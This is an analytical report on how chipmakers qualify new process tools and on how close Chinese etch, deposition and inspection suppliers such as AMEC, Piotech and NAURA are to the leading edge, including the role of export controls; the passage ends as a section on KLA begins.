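Qualification starts in the supplier's own laboratory, where sample wafers have to meet the chipmaker's target. Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, sends a new tool to a customer only after it passes these tests. Piotech finalizes the design only after the tool also passes on the customer's production line, according to the summary of its 2025 annual report (*2025年年度报告摘要*).

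The supplier then installs an evaluation tool in the customer's fab. The customer doesn't have to buy it, and Piotech's *招股说明书*, the prospectus for its 2022 stock market listing, warns that some demonstration machines may never sell.

Short test runs come next. Engineers put a few wafers through the new tool and the steps just before and after it, then measure the results and cut some wafers open. These runs can give useful results within days or weeks, so how long this stage takes depends mostly on how many engineers are available and how often they have to change the tool. Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, recommends starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*.

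Full-flow wafers go through the whole process and become finished chips. Engineers can split a batch between the new tool and the approved one and keep every other step the same. They need finished chips because a slightly different hole or film may cause an electrical fault that no earlier measurement reveals. By a common rule of thumb, a wafer spends one to one and a half days in the fab per patterned layer, so a chip with 80 layers takes about three to four months. Adding engineers does little to shorten this. If the tool needs three rounds, with changes after each, this stage alone takes eight to 12 months.

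The tool then has to run for months while engineers track particles, drift, throughput and breakdowns. Part of this wait is unavoidable, because observing six months of drift takes six months. But the chipmaker decides how many months are enough, so the length of this stage depends largely on how cautious it is.

If the results are good, the chipmaker adopts the tool as its tool of record for that step, sometimes alongside an existing supplier's tool. Repeat orders are easier, but acceptance can still take time. Piotech told investors that even when a customer has approved the process, three to 24 months can pass between shipping a tool and the customer accepting it, according to China Securities Journal (2022). The range is wide partly because customers' production lines may not be ready and their requirements may change.

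Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so most available figures cover several stages at once. The shortest figure comes from AMEC (2013), which announced that an unnamed Korean memory maker had approved one of its etchers for critical steps in making 20-nanometre flash memory.

| What the figure covers | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New customer or new process, from first discussions to acceptance | 6–24 months or longer | Piotech, in China Securities Journal |
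| Leading-edge line, from installation to approval | 18–24 months | Tom's Hardware |
| AMEC's etcher for 20-nanometre flash memory | Under 12 months | AMEC |
| Tuning a new system from one of the largest vendors at a leading fab | 2–3 years | Gerald Yin of AMEC, in Tom's Hardware |
| Repeat order, from shipment to acceptance | 3–24 months | Piotech, in China Securities Journal |

Yin's figure may be a little high, because he was arguing that customers should be more patient with Chinese tools. Still, more staff and money might cut a two-year qualification to one year, but not to three months, because full-flow wafers take too long to process.

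Chipmakers test an approved tool again for the next chip generation. AMEC's Korean customer began testing the same etcher for 15-nanometre chips soon after approving it for 20-nanometre ones. The customer later made the machine its "Production Tool of Record" for critical 16-nanometre steps and ordered more, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AMEC bags repeat orders for etch tool from Korean memory stalwart*.

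### Why chipmakers resist changes

A cheaper tool rarely saves enough to justify much risk to production. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) cites Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights as saying that Chinese tools can cost 20–30% less than comparable foreign ones. A 25% discount on a $5 million etcher saves $1.25 million. Suppose the etcher processes 5,000 wafers a month, each worth $10,000. If it spoiled 1% of the chips, the chipmaker would lose $500,000 a month, which would cancel out the discount in two and a half months.

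The chipmaker may also notice the problem late. If a fault in an early step showed up only in finished chips three months later, another 15,000 wafers could already have passed through the tool. These are round numbers for illustration, but a chipmaker might refuse a tool that is almost as good as its current one because of this risk.

In the 1990s, Intel turned this caution into a formal policy called Copy Exactly. Its factories had previously made their own changes to equipment and recipes when they adopted a new process, and some took about a year to match the original fab's yield. Under the policy, engineers reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They can make a change only if an exact copy is physically impossible or the change would bring an "overwhelming competitive benefit" (quoted in WikiChip). Suppliers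 can't modify a part once Intel has approved it.

Intel still describes its new processes as "transferred identically from a central development fab" to its factories. If Intel chooses a supplier's tool during development, the supplier can therefore expect orders from every factory that uses the process. A supplier that isn't chosen then may have to wait for the next process generation, because adding its tool later would change the process.

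Intel's Copy Exactly policy is especially hard on new suppliers. Their tools tend to need more fixes than an established vendor's mature design, and they may need permission for each one. But the policy applies when Intel transfers a process to its factories, not while it is developing one, so the best time for a new supplier to approach a chipmaker is several years before volume production, when the chipmaker is still choosing its tools. Other chipmakers may have looser rules, but they face the same risk of losing yield.

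### AMEC's route to 5 nanometres

AMEC is the best-documented recent newcomer in etching, though it published many of the documents itself, including *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Launches Second-Generation Etch Tool for 22nm and Beyond* (2011) and *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Ships Primo AD-RIE(TM) Tool to SMIC* (2012). By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The early dates come from Silicon Semiconductor's *Continued growth*, and the announcement about TSMC comes from Li's *AMEC 5nm plasma etching tools verified by TSMC*.

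| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | AMEC starts up in Shanghai | China Daily |
| 2007 | AMEC makes its debut at a trade fair in Japan | Silicon Semiconductor |
| About 2010 | Five leading customers' fabs have its etchers, with repeat orders for 65- and 45-nanometre production | Silicon Semiconductor |
| July 2011 | AMEC launches a second-generation etcher for 22 nanometres and below | AMEC |
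| March 2012 | SMIC has installed the new etcher for 32- and 28-nanometre chips | AMEC |
| April 2013 | A Korean memory maker has approved a newer etcher for 20-nanometre flash memory | AMEC |
| After April 2013 | The same etcher becomes a tool of record for 16-nanometre flash memory | Silicon Semiconductor |
| December 2018 | AMEC announces that TSMC has verified its 5-nanometre etchers | Li |

AMEC had patient investors and a lot of help from the state. It had raised more than $190 million in venture capital by about 2010. AMEC's *招股说明书* (stock market prospectus, 2019) lists national research projects for 65–45 nanometres from 2009, 32–22 from 2011, 22–14 from 2013 and 14–7 from 2016. These projects supported AMEC's work on each new generation before the company could rely on sales from that generation.

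AMEC's 14 years are close to the 13 ASML took to get from its first EUV prototypes to chips in a product on sale. But AMEC had production orders for less advanced chips after about six years. It could use that income and experience to develop harder processes, whereas ASML had no easier market to start selling EUV scanners in.

### One approved step is not a whole etch line

AMEC's 2018 announcement doesn't show that TSMC was ready to use its etchers throughout a 5-nanometre fab. *国产半导体设备的最强音*, a China Merchants Securities broker's note from July 2019, described AMEC's etchers as still undergoing customer verification on 5- and 7-nanometre lines. In its prospectus a month earlier, AMEC claimed production use only down to 7 nanometres and listed an etcher for logic chips below 7 nanometres as still at the research stage at the end of 2018.

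That research project may have been for a later model, so it doesn't refute the announcement. TSMC had probably accepted AMEC's results on particular steps while it was still preparing the 5-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2020.

In April 2021, Yin said that a leading international customer used AMEC's etchers for "several key steps" at 5 nanometres and below, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese firm says its high-end etching equipment already used* (2021). AMEC didn't name the customer, but only TSMC and Samsung were mass-producing such chips at the time. AMEC now says its tools cover chips down to 3 nanometres and that TSMC's supply chain uses some of them, according to TrendForce's *China’s AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026). TSMC hasn't publicly confirmed how many steps AMEC's tools perform.

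Qualifying tools for every step in a process takes much longer than qualifying them for a few. Suppose a process has 100 etch steps and a newcomer can qualify its tools for ten at a time, with each group taking 18 months. Covering the whole process would take 15 years. The actual time would probably be shorter, because success on one hole or trench helps with similar ones and easy steps take less time. But the chipmaker will introduce several new process generations in those 15 years, and the newcomer will have to repeat some of the work for each.

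A chipmaker that wants a lower price from Lam or Tokyo Electron may need to qualify a second supplier for only a few expensive steps. But a country that wants to make chips without foreign etchers needs a qualified domestic tool for every etch step, so it still couldn't finish a wafer with tools approved for 95 steps out of 100.

### Newcomers in deposition

Piotech waited about three years between delivering its first deposition tool and getting a production order. In 2011, it sent SMIC a machine for plasma-enhanced CVD (PECVD), which uses a plasma to help the gases react. The machine passed its production-line tests in 2013, and SMIC ordered the first one for volume production in 2014, according to China Securities Journal (2021).

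AMEC's approval in Korea took less than a third of that time, but the Korean customer was testing AMEC's third generation of etcher, while SMIC was testing Piotech's first 300-millimetre PECVD tool. AMEC's time of under 12 months therefore better indicates how fast an experienced supplier can add a step than how fast a new one can enter the market.

By mid-2021 Piotech had shipped more than 150 tools and offered 16 versions of its PECVD machine for different processes. Its ALD tools were still in verification then, and remained so in 2022. Piotech told investors that sales had grown slowly partly because ALD matters most for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below and for the most advanced memory, and few Chinese fabs could make either. A Chinese supplier with a promising tool might therefore have very few domestic fabs where it could qualify it.

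Piotech and AMEC aren't fully independent examples, since AMEC owned 11% of Piotech in 2019. Outside China, the Finnish company Beneq makes ALD tools. Its Transform cluster tool has qualified for volume production of gallium nitride power chips and radio-frequency filters, according to a company announcement that SEMI carries. These specialised chips don't use leading-edge logic processes. Beneq doesn't say how long qualification took, so its example shows only that a small company can enter an easier part of the market without China's state support or protected customers.

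### The US government's 2015 finding

In 2015 the US Commerce Department concluded that China could make plasma etchers comparable to some American ones. American companies needed a licence to sell certain etchers to China, and SEMI had asked for a review in July 2014, arguing that the rule was pointless because Chinese companies already made similar machines.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began its assessment that September. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the review covered dry etchers that cut mainly in one direction and met two conditions:

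- The etcher could produce features of 65 nanometres or smaller.
- Its results varied by no more than 10% across the wafer (three standard deviations), with at most the outer 2 millimetres left out.

Officials consulted exporters and other government agencies. They also visited a Chinese company that made such etchers and a Chinese foundry that used one, according to the Federal Register (2015). The published decision doesn't name either company or report any side-by-side measurements. AMEC is a likely candidate for the toolmaker, since it was already selling etchers for 65-nanometre production.

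The department concluded in February 2015 that Chinese etchers were available "in sufficient quantity, and of comparable quality", so the American control no longer served its purpose. It proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, remove these etchers from its list. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers and related software and technology eligible for an exception for civilian customers, so qualifying exports no longer needed an individual licence.

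The United States abolished the exception for all products in 2020, and in October 2022 it introduced much broader controls on equipment for making advanced chips.

The finding is strong evidence of market entry, because officials went to see a tool in use and made a decision that affected national security policy. But they compared the Chinese etchers with a 65-nanometre threshold when the leading edge was 14 nanometres. They also published no findings about where the parts came from, so the decision isn't evidence of independent supply. No government has made a similar finding for EUV scanners, even for an old model.

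### Who will test a Chinese tool?

Chinese toolmakers have found it harder since 2015 to get approval at the most advanced foreign fabs. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese tools from its 2-nanometre production lines, partly because a proposed US law could penalise chipmakers that used them. If that is right, AMEC could lose its place on TSMC's newest lines even if its etchers work well. A move to a new process generation is a convenient time to drop a supplier, because the chipmaker has to qualify tools for it anyway.

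In *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the two memory makers were gradually replacing some Chinese tools with tools from South Korea, the US and elsewhere. A month later, Reuters reported that both were testing AMEC's etchers for possible use at their factories in China. Both reports could be true if the companies want fewer Chinese tools in South Korea but a local alternative for their Chinese factories.

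Reuters' sources said Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC's tools about two years earlier, when they weren't sure Washington would keep letting them import American tools. The United States withdrew their standing permission in 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026. The sources said the companies also worried about losing repairs and spare parts for the Western tools they already had. They wanted AMEC as a backup supplier to maintain and upgrade existing lines, not to expand. Samsung denied testing AMEC's equipment for its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

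TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026) points out that neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has confirmed an order, and that the tests don't show the etchers are ready for production. Two years without a decision is a long time compared with AMEC's quick approval in Korea in 2013. But the delay is weak evidence about the quality of the tools, because a company that only wants a backup has no reason to hurry and may also want to avoid annoying Washington.

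Even Chinese fabs can be reluctant to try domestic tools. On 17 May 2026 Chang and Yin appeared together on Chinese state television to ask chipmakers for more trials on working production lines. Chang argued that domestic tools can't improve without them, and Yin said Chinese customers still choose foreign tools out of habit. Yin has an obvious interest in saying so, and habit is probably not the main reason, because a small loss of yield can quickly cancel out a discount. Chang also said that SMIC had bought at least 800 AMEC tools, so the reluctance doesn't apply to every Chinese tool.

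Yin offered AMEC's first large machine for making display panels as an example of faster progress. AMEC says it had a prototype within 12 months of entering that market in December 2023, met a customer's specifications four months later, and shipped the machine to a production line within 18 months. Tom's Hardware says nobody has independently verified these dates. Display panels have much larger features than advanced chips, so the example is a poor guide to how quickly a chipmaker could approve an etcher.

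Chinese fabs would lose some output in the short term if they ran more trials of Chinese tools. SMIC already lost yield in 2025 because of problems maintaining and validating equipment, and some of its foreign tools reportedly stand idle for lack of spare parts and service. A fab with too few working tools has more reason to try Chinese ones but less spare capacity to test them.

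## How close are Chinese process tools to the leading edge?

Chinese firms make good enough etch, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools for many steps at the 28-nanometre generation, and some of their tools help make memory chips that are close to the world's best. They remain far behind in tools for atomic layer deposition (ALD) and for making the newest logic chips. Market shares don't measure this gap well, partly because analysts count different things and partly because export controls and Chinese rules both push fabs to buy domestic tools.

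### Good enough for which chip?

A tool is adequate for a process if a fab can use it on a particular step and still make enough working chips at an acceptable cost. It is leading-edge-capable if it is adequate for the most advanced process in volume production. In late 2026 that means 2-nanometre logic chips and 3D NAND memory with more than 300 layers. Logic and memory have different requirements, so an etcher can be leading-edge-capable in one but not the other.

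Six measurable properties matter most.

| Property | What engineers measure | Why newer chips are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Variation in width, depth or thickness across a wafer and between wafers | The same error is a larger share of a smaller feature |
| Defects | Particles and flaws the tool adds to each wafer | Smaller particles become fatal |
| Throughput | Wafers per hour | Each wafer goes through more steps |
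| Uptime | Share of the time the tool is ready to run | A fab with more steps needs more spare machines |
| Aspect ratio | Depth of a hole divided by its width | More memory layers need deeper holes |
| Yield effect | Change in the share of working chips when the tool replaces the approved one | Small losses add up over more steps |

Suppose the widths of the lines an etcher makes vary by 2 nanometres. The narrowest wires are about 45 nanometres wide at the 28-nanometre generation and about 12 nanometres wide at the 3-nanometre generation (these names no longer describe a real dimension). The variation is therefore 4% of the wire's width at the 28-nanometre generation and 17% at the 3-nanometre generation. If the chip can tolerate 10%, the etcher is precise enough only for the 28-nanometre generation.

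Defects have a similar effect. A common estimate of yield is:

yield = e^(−A × D × n)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects that each step adds per square centimetre, and n is the number of steps. If D is 0.001, a chip of one square centimetre made in 50 steps has a yield of 95%. Suppose a 3-nanometre process has 100 such steps, and D doubles because smaller particles can ruin a chip. The yield falls to 82%, or to 20% for an AI processor of eight square centimetres. Designers can rescue some of the defective chips by switching off faulty blocks. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how an unchanged tool can become unusable when the process advances.

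Low throughput and uptime are less serious because a fab can buy more machines. Castellano estimates that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month needs 125 etchers at 28 nanometres and 350 at 7 nanometres without EUV. If Chinese etchers were 10% slower than foreign ones and ran 80% of the time instead of 90%, the fab would need 25% more of them, or about 31 extra machines at 28 nanometres and 88 at 7.

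Lower prices could make up for part of this. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon et al., 2026), a research note from the investment firm Bernstein, reports that Chinese vendors can undercut foreign ones by about 20%. In this example, a 20% discount would exactly offset the cost of buying 25% more machines, but it would not cover the extra floor space, staff and maintenance.

### The evidence by category

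NAURA has the broadest range of the Chinese toolmakers, including PVD and CVD machines. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that its furnaces make up more than 60% of the equipment on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, which presumably means more than 60% of the furnaces. NAURA also supplies etchers for memory with more than 300 layers. It has etchers on SMIC's 14-nanometre logic line and is testing them at 7 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*.

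AMEC has developed 26 types of etcher and 24 types of thin-film tool, plus a few for polishing and metrology. It wants to offer more than 100 types within five years, partly by buying other companies, according to TechNode's *China's AMEC targets more than 100 high-end semiconductor equipment types* (2026). Piotech, which makes CVD and ALD tools, now also makes machines that bond wafers together. Its share of the plasma-enhanced CVD tools on the production lines of YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has risen from 15% to 30%.

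A second *China Semicap* note by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) estimates how much of China's spending on each type of tool went to Chinese vendors in 2025. The table shows these estimates next to CSET's figures for shares of world sales.

| Category | Chinese share of world sales (CSET) | Chinese share of China's purchases, 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | Most advanced use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
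| Dry etch | 11% (2024) | 31% | 3D NAND above 300 layers (NAURA), some logic steps at 5 nm (AMEC) |
| CVD | 7% (2024) | 27% for all deposition | 3D NAND at YMTC (Piotech) |
| PVD | 10% (2024) | Included in deposition | No clear report |
| ALD | Under 1% (2024) | Included in deposition | No clear report |
| Cleaning | No separate figure | No figure | 28 nm logic at Hua Hong (ACM Research) |
| Polishing | Almost 11% (2023) | No figure | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT fabs, generation not stated (Hwatsing) |

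The two sets of percentages roughly agree after adjusting for China's share of the world market. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so both columns largely cover the same sales. China bought about 41% of the world's wafer fab equipment in 2025, by Lin and colleagues' count. If it bought the same proportion of the world's etchers, Chinese toolmakers' 31% share in China would be about 13% of world sales, close to CSET's 11% for the year before.

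Etch is China's most impressive category. CSET puts the dry etch market at about $18.5 billion in 2024, so China's 11% share was worth roughly $2 billion, split almost evenly between NAURA and AMEC. Its 35% share of dry stripping tools was worth only about $100 million. In deposition, Piotech gained nearly all of its CVD market share in two years.

ALD is the weakest area. AMEC and Piotech both sell ALD tools, but apparently not many fabs have approved them.

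AMEC had installed 8,800 chambers by June 2026, an average of 40 per production line, based on China Daily's figures. If each machine has four chambers, that is ten machines per line, while Castellano's 7-nanometre fab would need 350 etchers. Lines vary greatly in size, but AMEC probably supplies a small part of the typical one. The total is good evidence that AMEC can build reliable machines in quantity, but weaker evidence about the leading edge, because it includes chambers used for both old and new processes.

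TrendForce also cites a report that AMEC's 5-nanometre etcher has entered validation at TSMC. AMEC announced in 2018 that TSMC had verified such a tool, so the report may refer to a newer model or to the earlier verification.

### Why localisation rates disagree

The localisation rate is the share of equipment in Chinese fabs that comes from Chinese firms. Estimates for 2025 range from 21% to 35%.

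| Source of the estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% | 35% | Equipment used in China, with no statement of whether this means money or machines |
| Deloitte China | No figure | 35% | A Chinese equipment market of $55.9 billion |
| Yole Group | No figure | 23.2% | Not stated |
| Lin and colleagues | 16% | 21% | Money spent on wafer fab equipment in China |
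| TechNews, using SEMI data | 13.6% | No figure | Not stated |

The association's figures come from TrendForce, which also reports that the rate has passed 40% for etch and thin-film deposition. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) gives Deloitte's figure, and another TrendForce article gives TechNews' figure. The 23.2% comes from Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*.

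Lin and colleagues' estimate is the easiest to check. They add $39.2 billion of imports, from Chinese customs data, to about $11 billion of revenue at Chinese toolmakers. Their estimate may be a little low, because some imported machines are in storage in case of further export controls. Chinese vendors also record revenue almost a year after an order, compared with one or two quarters for foreign vendors, so a fast-growing Chinese vendor's revenue trails its deliveries.

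Most of the remaining gap could come from counting machines instead of money. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes the 35% as a share of installed tools. If the average Chinese tool cost half as much as the average import, 21% of the money would buy 35% of the machines. Such a ratio is plausible because the imports include scanners that cost tens of millions of dollars each.

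This explanation doesn't fit Deloitte's version, which treats the 35% as a share of a market measured in dollars. That would make Chinese sales almost $20 billion, nearly twice Lin and colleagues' total. Deloitte's market is also larger than theirs and may include testing and packaging machines. Deloitte may have taken the percentage from the association, but the published accounts don't show what total either of them used as the denominator.

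Castellano's figure of 6.5% for 2025 looks much lower, but the "global" market of $41.4 billion it is based on is probably an estimate of Chinese imports. SEMI puts world sales of wafer fab equipment at $116.9 billion that year, so $41.4 billion can't be the global market. Castellano also gives the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China as $26.8 billion, or 65% of a total, which makes the total about $41 billion. The same calculation for 2024 gives $37.9 billion, exactly the customs figure for China's imports that year.

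The 6.5%, by contrast, is probably a share of the world market. It would be worth $7.6 billion, a believable total for the six Chinese companies Castellano counts. A 6.5% share of $41.4 billion would be only $2.7 billion, and NAURA alone had revenue of nearly $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*. Castellano's statement that only 65% of the equipment sold in China was imported shouldn't count as independent support for a localisation rate of 35%, because elsewhere in the article the 65% is the top five suppliers' share of imports.

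Yole expects the localisation rate to reach 39% by 2030, while Lin and colleagues expect 43% by 2028. In May 2026, they raised their forecast of China's equipment spending because Chinese memory makers had sped up their expansion.

### YMTC's factories

YMTC, based in Wuhan, is the best test of Chinese process tools because it makes advanced chips and the United States has restricted its purchases since December 2022. Its two fabs can together process 200,000 wafers a month. A third should open in late 2026 and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. Reuters reported in April that Chinese companies had supplied more than half of the third fab's equipment, including critical tools for stacking chip layers.

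YMTC wants a larger share of the equipment in its fourth fab to be Chinese, at least 60% and possibly as much as 70%, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which cites Reuters. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) also gives the 70% figure. The fab would make YMTC's most advanced chips, with more than 300 layers. But construction won't start until 2027 and YMTC hasn't placed formal orders, so the 70% is a goal and not yet evidence of what Chinese tools can do.

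Other Chinese chipmakers have relied much less on domestic tools. An earlier Tom's Hardware comparison gives localisation rates of 22% and 18% for two SMIC fabs, and 20% for both a Hua Hong fab and the memory maker CXMT. 3D NAND suits Chinese toolmakers better because each generation adds layers instead of shrinking features. YMTC can keep using the same scanners for 128, 232 or 300 layers if its etchers can cut through stacks 7 to 10 microns thick. This makes etch and deposition more important relative to lithography, China's weakest category.

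YMTC still can't do without foreign tools. It hasn't published a list of the steps that need them, but there are four likely areas:

- **Lithography:** YMTC imports its scanners, and Chinese immersion scanners are only starting tests in fabs.
- **Coater/developers:** Lin and colleagues rank these with lithography as the two types of equipment with the lowest localisation rates.
- **Inspection and metrology:** Chinese vendors had only about 10% of China's spending on these in 2025.
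- **The deepest holes:** YMTC still needed Lam Research's equipment in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

Chinese etchers may have replaced some of Lam's since then. Reuters' "vertical stacking" could refer to depositing the layers, etching holes through them or bonding wafers together, so the report doesn't show whose tools etch the deepest holes. *YMTC ubrzava zamenu strane tehnologije* (2026) says Chinese vendors should gain most from the fourth fab in cleaning, polishing and etch. Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced NAND still depends partly on foreign equipment.

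A 70% target would be demanding even with those exceptions. If scanners took 15% of the fab's equipment budget and were all imported, Chinese firms would have to supply 82% of everything else. The target would be easier to reach if YMTC counts machines instead of money, but the reports don't specify which it counts.

TechNode (2024) reported that YMTC's latest chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields. TechInsights took apart one of YMTC's newer chips and found a simpler design and smaller dies than it expected. Its analysts interpreted this as a way to cope with low yields from immature Chinese tools. They inferred this from the finished chip and did not measure the fab's yield, but their interpretation agrees with the TechNode report.

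YMTC's market position has improved since then. It had 11.8% of the world NAND market in 2025, according to a UBS estimate in the Reuters report. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reported that by August 2026 YMTC was close to SK Hynix in NAND revenue and sold a more advanced mix of layer counts.

These sales are good evidence that YMTC's process works, with whatever mix of tools it uses, but weaker evidence about its yield. Memory chips are scarce and expensive in 2026, so a fab can lose many chips to defects and still make a profit. A better test of yield will come when prices fall, or when YMTC decides whether to build two more fabs, which Tom's Hardware says depends on yields at the third.

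### How export controls protect Chinese toolmakers

Chinese fabs had little reason to help domestic toolmakers before the American export controls of October 2022. Lin and colleagues describe domestic tools at that time as backups. A fab could ramp up a new process faster with foreign tools, so it lost time and money by testing a Chinese alternative. Once fabs couldn't be sure of buying foreign tools, helping a Chinese supplier became the better choice.

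State support alone had achieved much less. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the Chinese share of the domestic market at only 10–15% before the controls, despite sustained support since 2014, and attributes this to weak demand from customers. But the controls can't explain all the growth, because in Lin and colleagues' figures the localisation rate had already doubled from 4% in 2019 to 8% in 2021. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may have contributed to this.

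By the end of 2025, Chinese authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unwritten, but officials typically reject applications that fall short. They grant exceptions for advanced lines that need tools no Chinese company makes. TrendForce (2026) reports that the requirement should rise to about 70% for older processes by 2027.

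The Chinese chipmaker Nexchip says it can receive subsidies if more than half of its equipment is Chinese for chips at 120 nanometres and older, or 25% for chips at 40 and 28 nanometres. The lower threshold for newer chips suggests that officials think Chinese tools are harder to use to make them.

A fab that faces these rules might choose a Chinese etcher that reduces its yield by 3%, because it would otherwise get no permit, no subsidy or no etcher. That purchase would raise the localisation rate as much as a purchase by a fab that had tested Chinese and foreign etchers and preferred the Chinese one. World market shares don't distinguish the two cases either, because CSET's data don't show where each sale took place.

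Purchases in categories where fabs still have a choice are better evidence. Most dry etchers are not banned, according to Lin and colleagues, and Lam's revenue in China grew by 36% in 2025, while Applied Materials' fell by 12% and Tokyo Electron's by 20%. Lin and colleagues attribute Lam's growth mainly to spending on advanced logic, where Lam is strong. Some of Lam's customers may have been stockpiling, but the sales suggest that China's most advanced logic fabs still prefer Lam's etchers for many steps.

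Chinese vendors are also gaining share among makers of older logic chips, who can buy foreign tools more easily. Lin and colleagues expect the vendors to gain another five to ten percentage points a year as more of their tools match foreign ones. These gains are stronger evidence of equal performance than sales to a sanctioned fab, although the information comes partly from the vendors and the 50% rule applies here too. Lin and colleagues also report that some new Chinese tools already perform about as well as foreign ones, while others still trail in yield and uptime.

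The United States may soon give Chinese toolmakers more protection. The MATCH Act, a bill House members introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion scanners and cold etchers to anyone in China. It would also further restrict YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and other named companies, cover some components, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls within 150 days.

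In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The MATCH Act was still attached to that bill in early December but had not become law. Senator Ruben Gallego considers the act too broad and said Congress might postpone it until 2027 if lawmakers can't agree on changes in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The Dutch government was lobbying against the act in Washington that week.

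The act would have mixed effects on Chinese etch companies. A ban on foreign cold etchers would all but force YMTC to use Chinese ones for its deepest holes. But a ban on immersion scanners could also stop Chinese chipmakers from building more advanced lines, leaving Chinese etch companies with fewer customers. Bernstein's analysts warned that the act could effectively freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level.

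### Can volume build capability?

Sales that begin because of protection can still lead to better tools. Lin and colleagues argue that the controls led Chinese fabs to share processes they had previously kept from domestic suppliers, and to test early prototypes on working production lines. Newcomers usually lack such access. The fabs reported problems, the toolmakers changed their designs, and the improved tools attracted smaller customers.

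TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) calls YMTC's third fab a possible proving ground for Chinese tools. Seventeen suppliers have signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near YMTC's fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). An engineer who works nearby can inspect a failed part the same day and bring back a modified one soon afterwards.

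Sales volume also funds research. Lin and colleagues expect Chinese toolmakers' revenue to grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $33 billion in 2028. If the toolmakers spent 18% of their 2028 revenue on research, the share NAURA spent in 2024, the total would be almost $6 billion, about as much as Applied Materials and Lam together spent in 2025. But many Chinese companies would share that money, and some would be developing the same machines. They are already competing hard on price, and Tom's Hardware reports that gross margins fell at every major Chinese vendor in 2025 despite record revenue.

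How much a toolmaker learns depends on which chips its customers make. With more machines in use at 28 nanometres, it can learn to reduce breakdowns and particles and to match chambers, but not to etch the structures inside a 2-nanometre transistor, because 28-nanometre chips don't have them.

China's spending on wafer fab equipment is shifting towards chips that are harder to make. Lin and colleagues estimate that advanced logic's share rose from 10% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, and they expect memory to become the largest category in 2028. Chinese etch and CVD companies should therefore keep closing the gap in 3D NAND, where they can practise on chips that compete with the world's best. In logic they can learn at 7 nanometres and perhaps 5, but no Chinese fab makes 2-nanometre chips in volume. The foreign fabs that make them are becoming less willing to use Chinese tools, so the gap in logic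 is likely to last longer.

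## Why does KLA lead wafer inspection?

KLA combines optics that are hard to make with software that it has refined in the most advanced fabs. It also sells many types of tool in small numbers, so a newcomer can rarely earn back the cost of developing a rival to any one of them. Other companies lead in a few categories, including microscopes that measure line widths and machines that inspect EUV reticles with EUV light. High-end optical inspection is harder to enter than most kinds of etching, but easier than EUV lithography.

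### How large the lead is and where it ends

Estimates of KLA's share of process control in 2025 range from 58% (Trefis) to 73.8% (24/7 Wall St.). Much of the gap comes from the market size each source assumes. OpenCapital lists KLA's revenue for the September 2025 quarter as $1.5 billion from wafer inspection and $667 million from "patterning", which covers metrology and reticle inspection. At that rate, the two categories would bring in about $8.7 billion a year. That is 58% of a $15 billion market, but 67% of the $12.9 billion market that 24/7 Wall St. uses.

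The estimates differ less on KLA's lead over its nearest rival. Trefis puts KLA at about seven times its closest competitor, and 24/7 Wall St. gives shares of 73.8% for KLA and 9.8% for Applied Materials, a ratio of about 7.5.

Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) puts process control at 7.4% of spending on wafer fab equipment in 2025. This is probably KLA's share alone, since $8.7 billion is 7.4% of SEMI's $116.9 billion total. Process control tools from all suppliers made up 11–13% of spending.

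Analysts publish few current market shares for individual tool types, so the table mostly ranks the suppliers. Onto is American, Nova and Camtek are Israeli, and Lasertec is Japanese. HMI is an electron-beam company that ASML bought in 2016.

| Category | What the tool does | Leading suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
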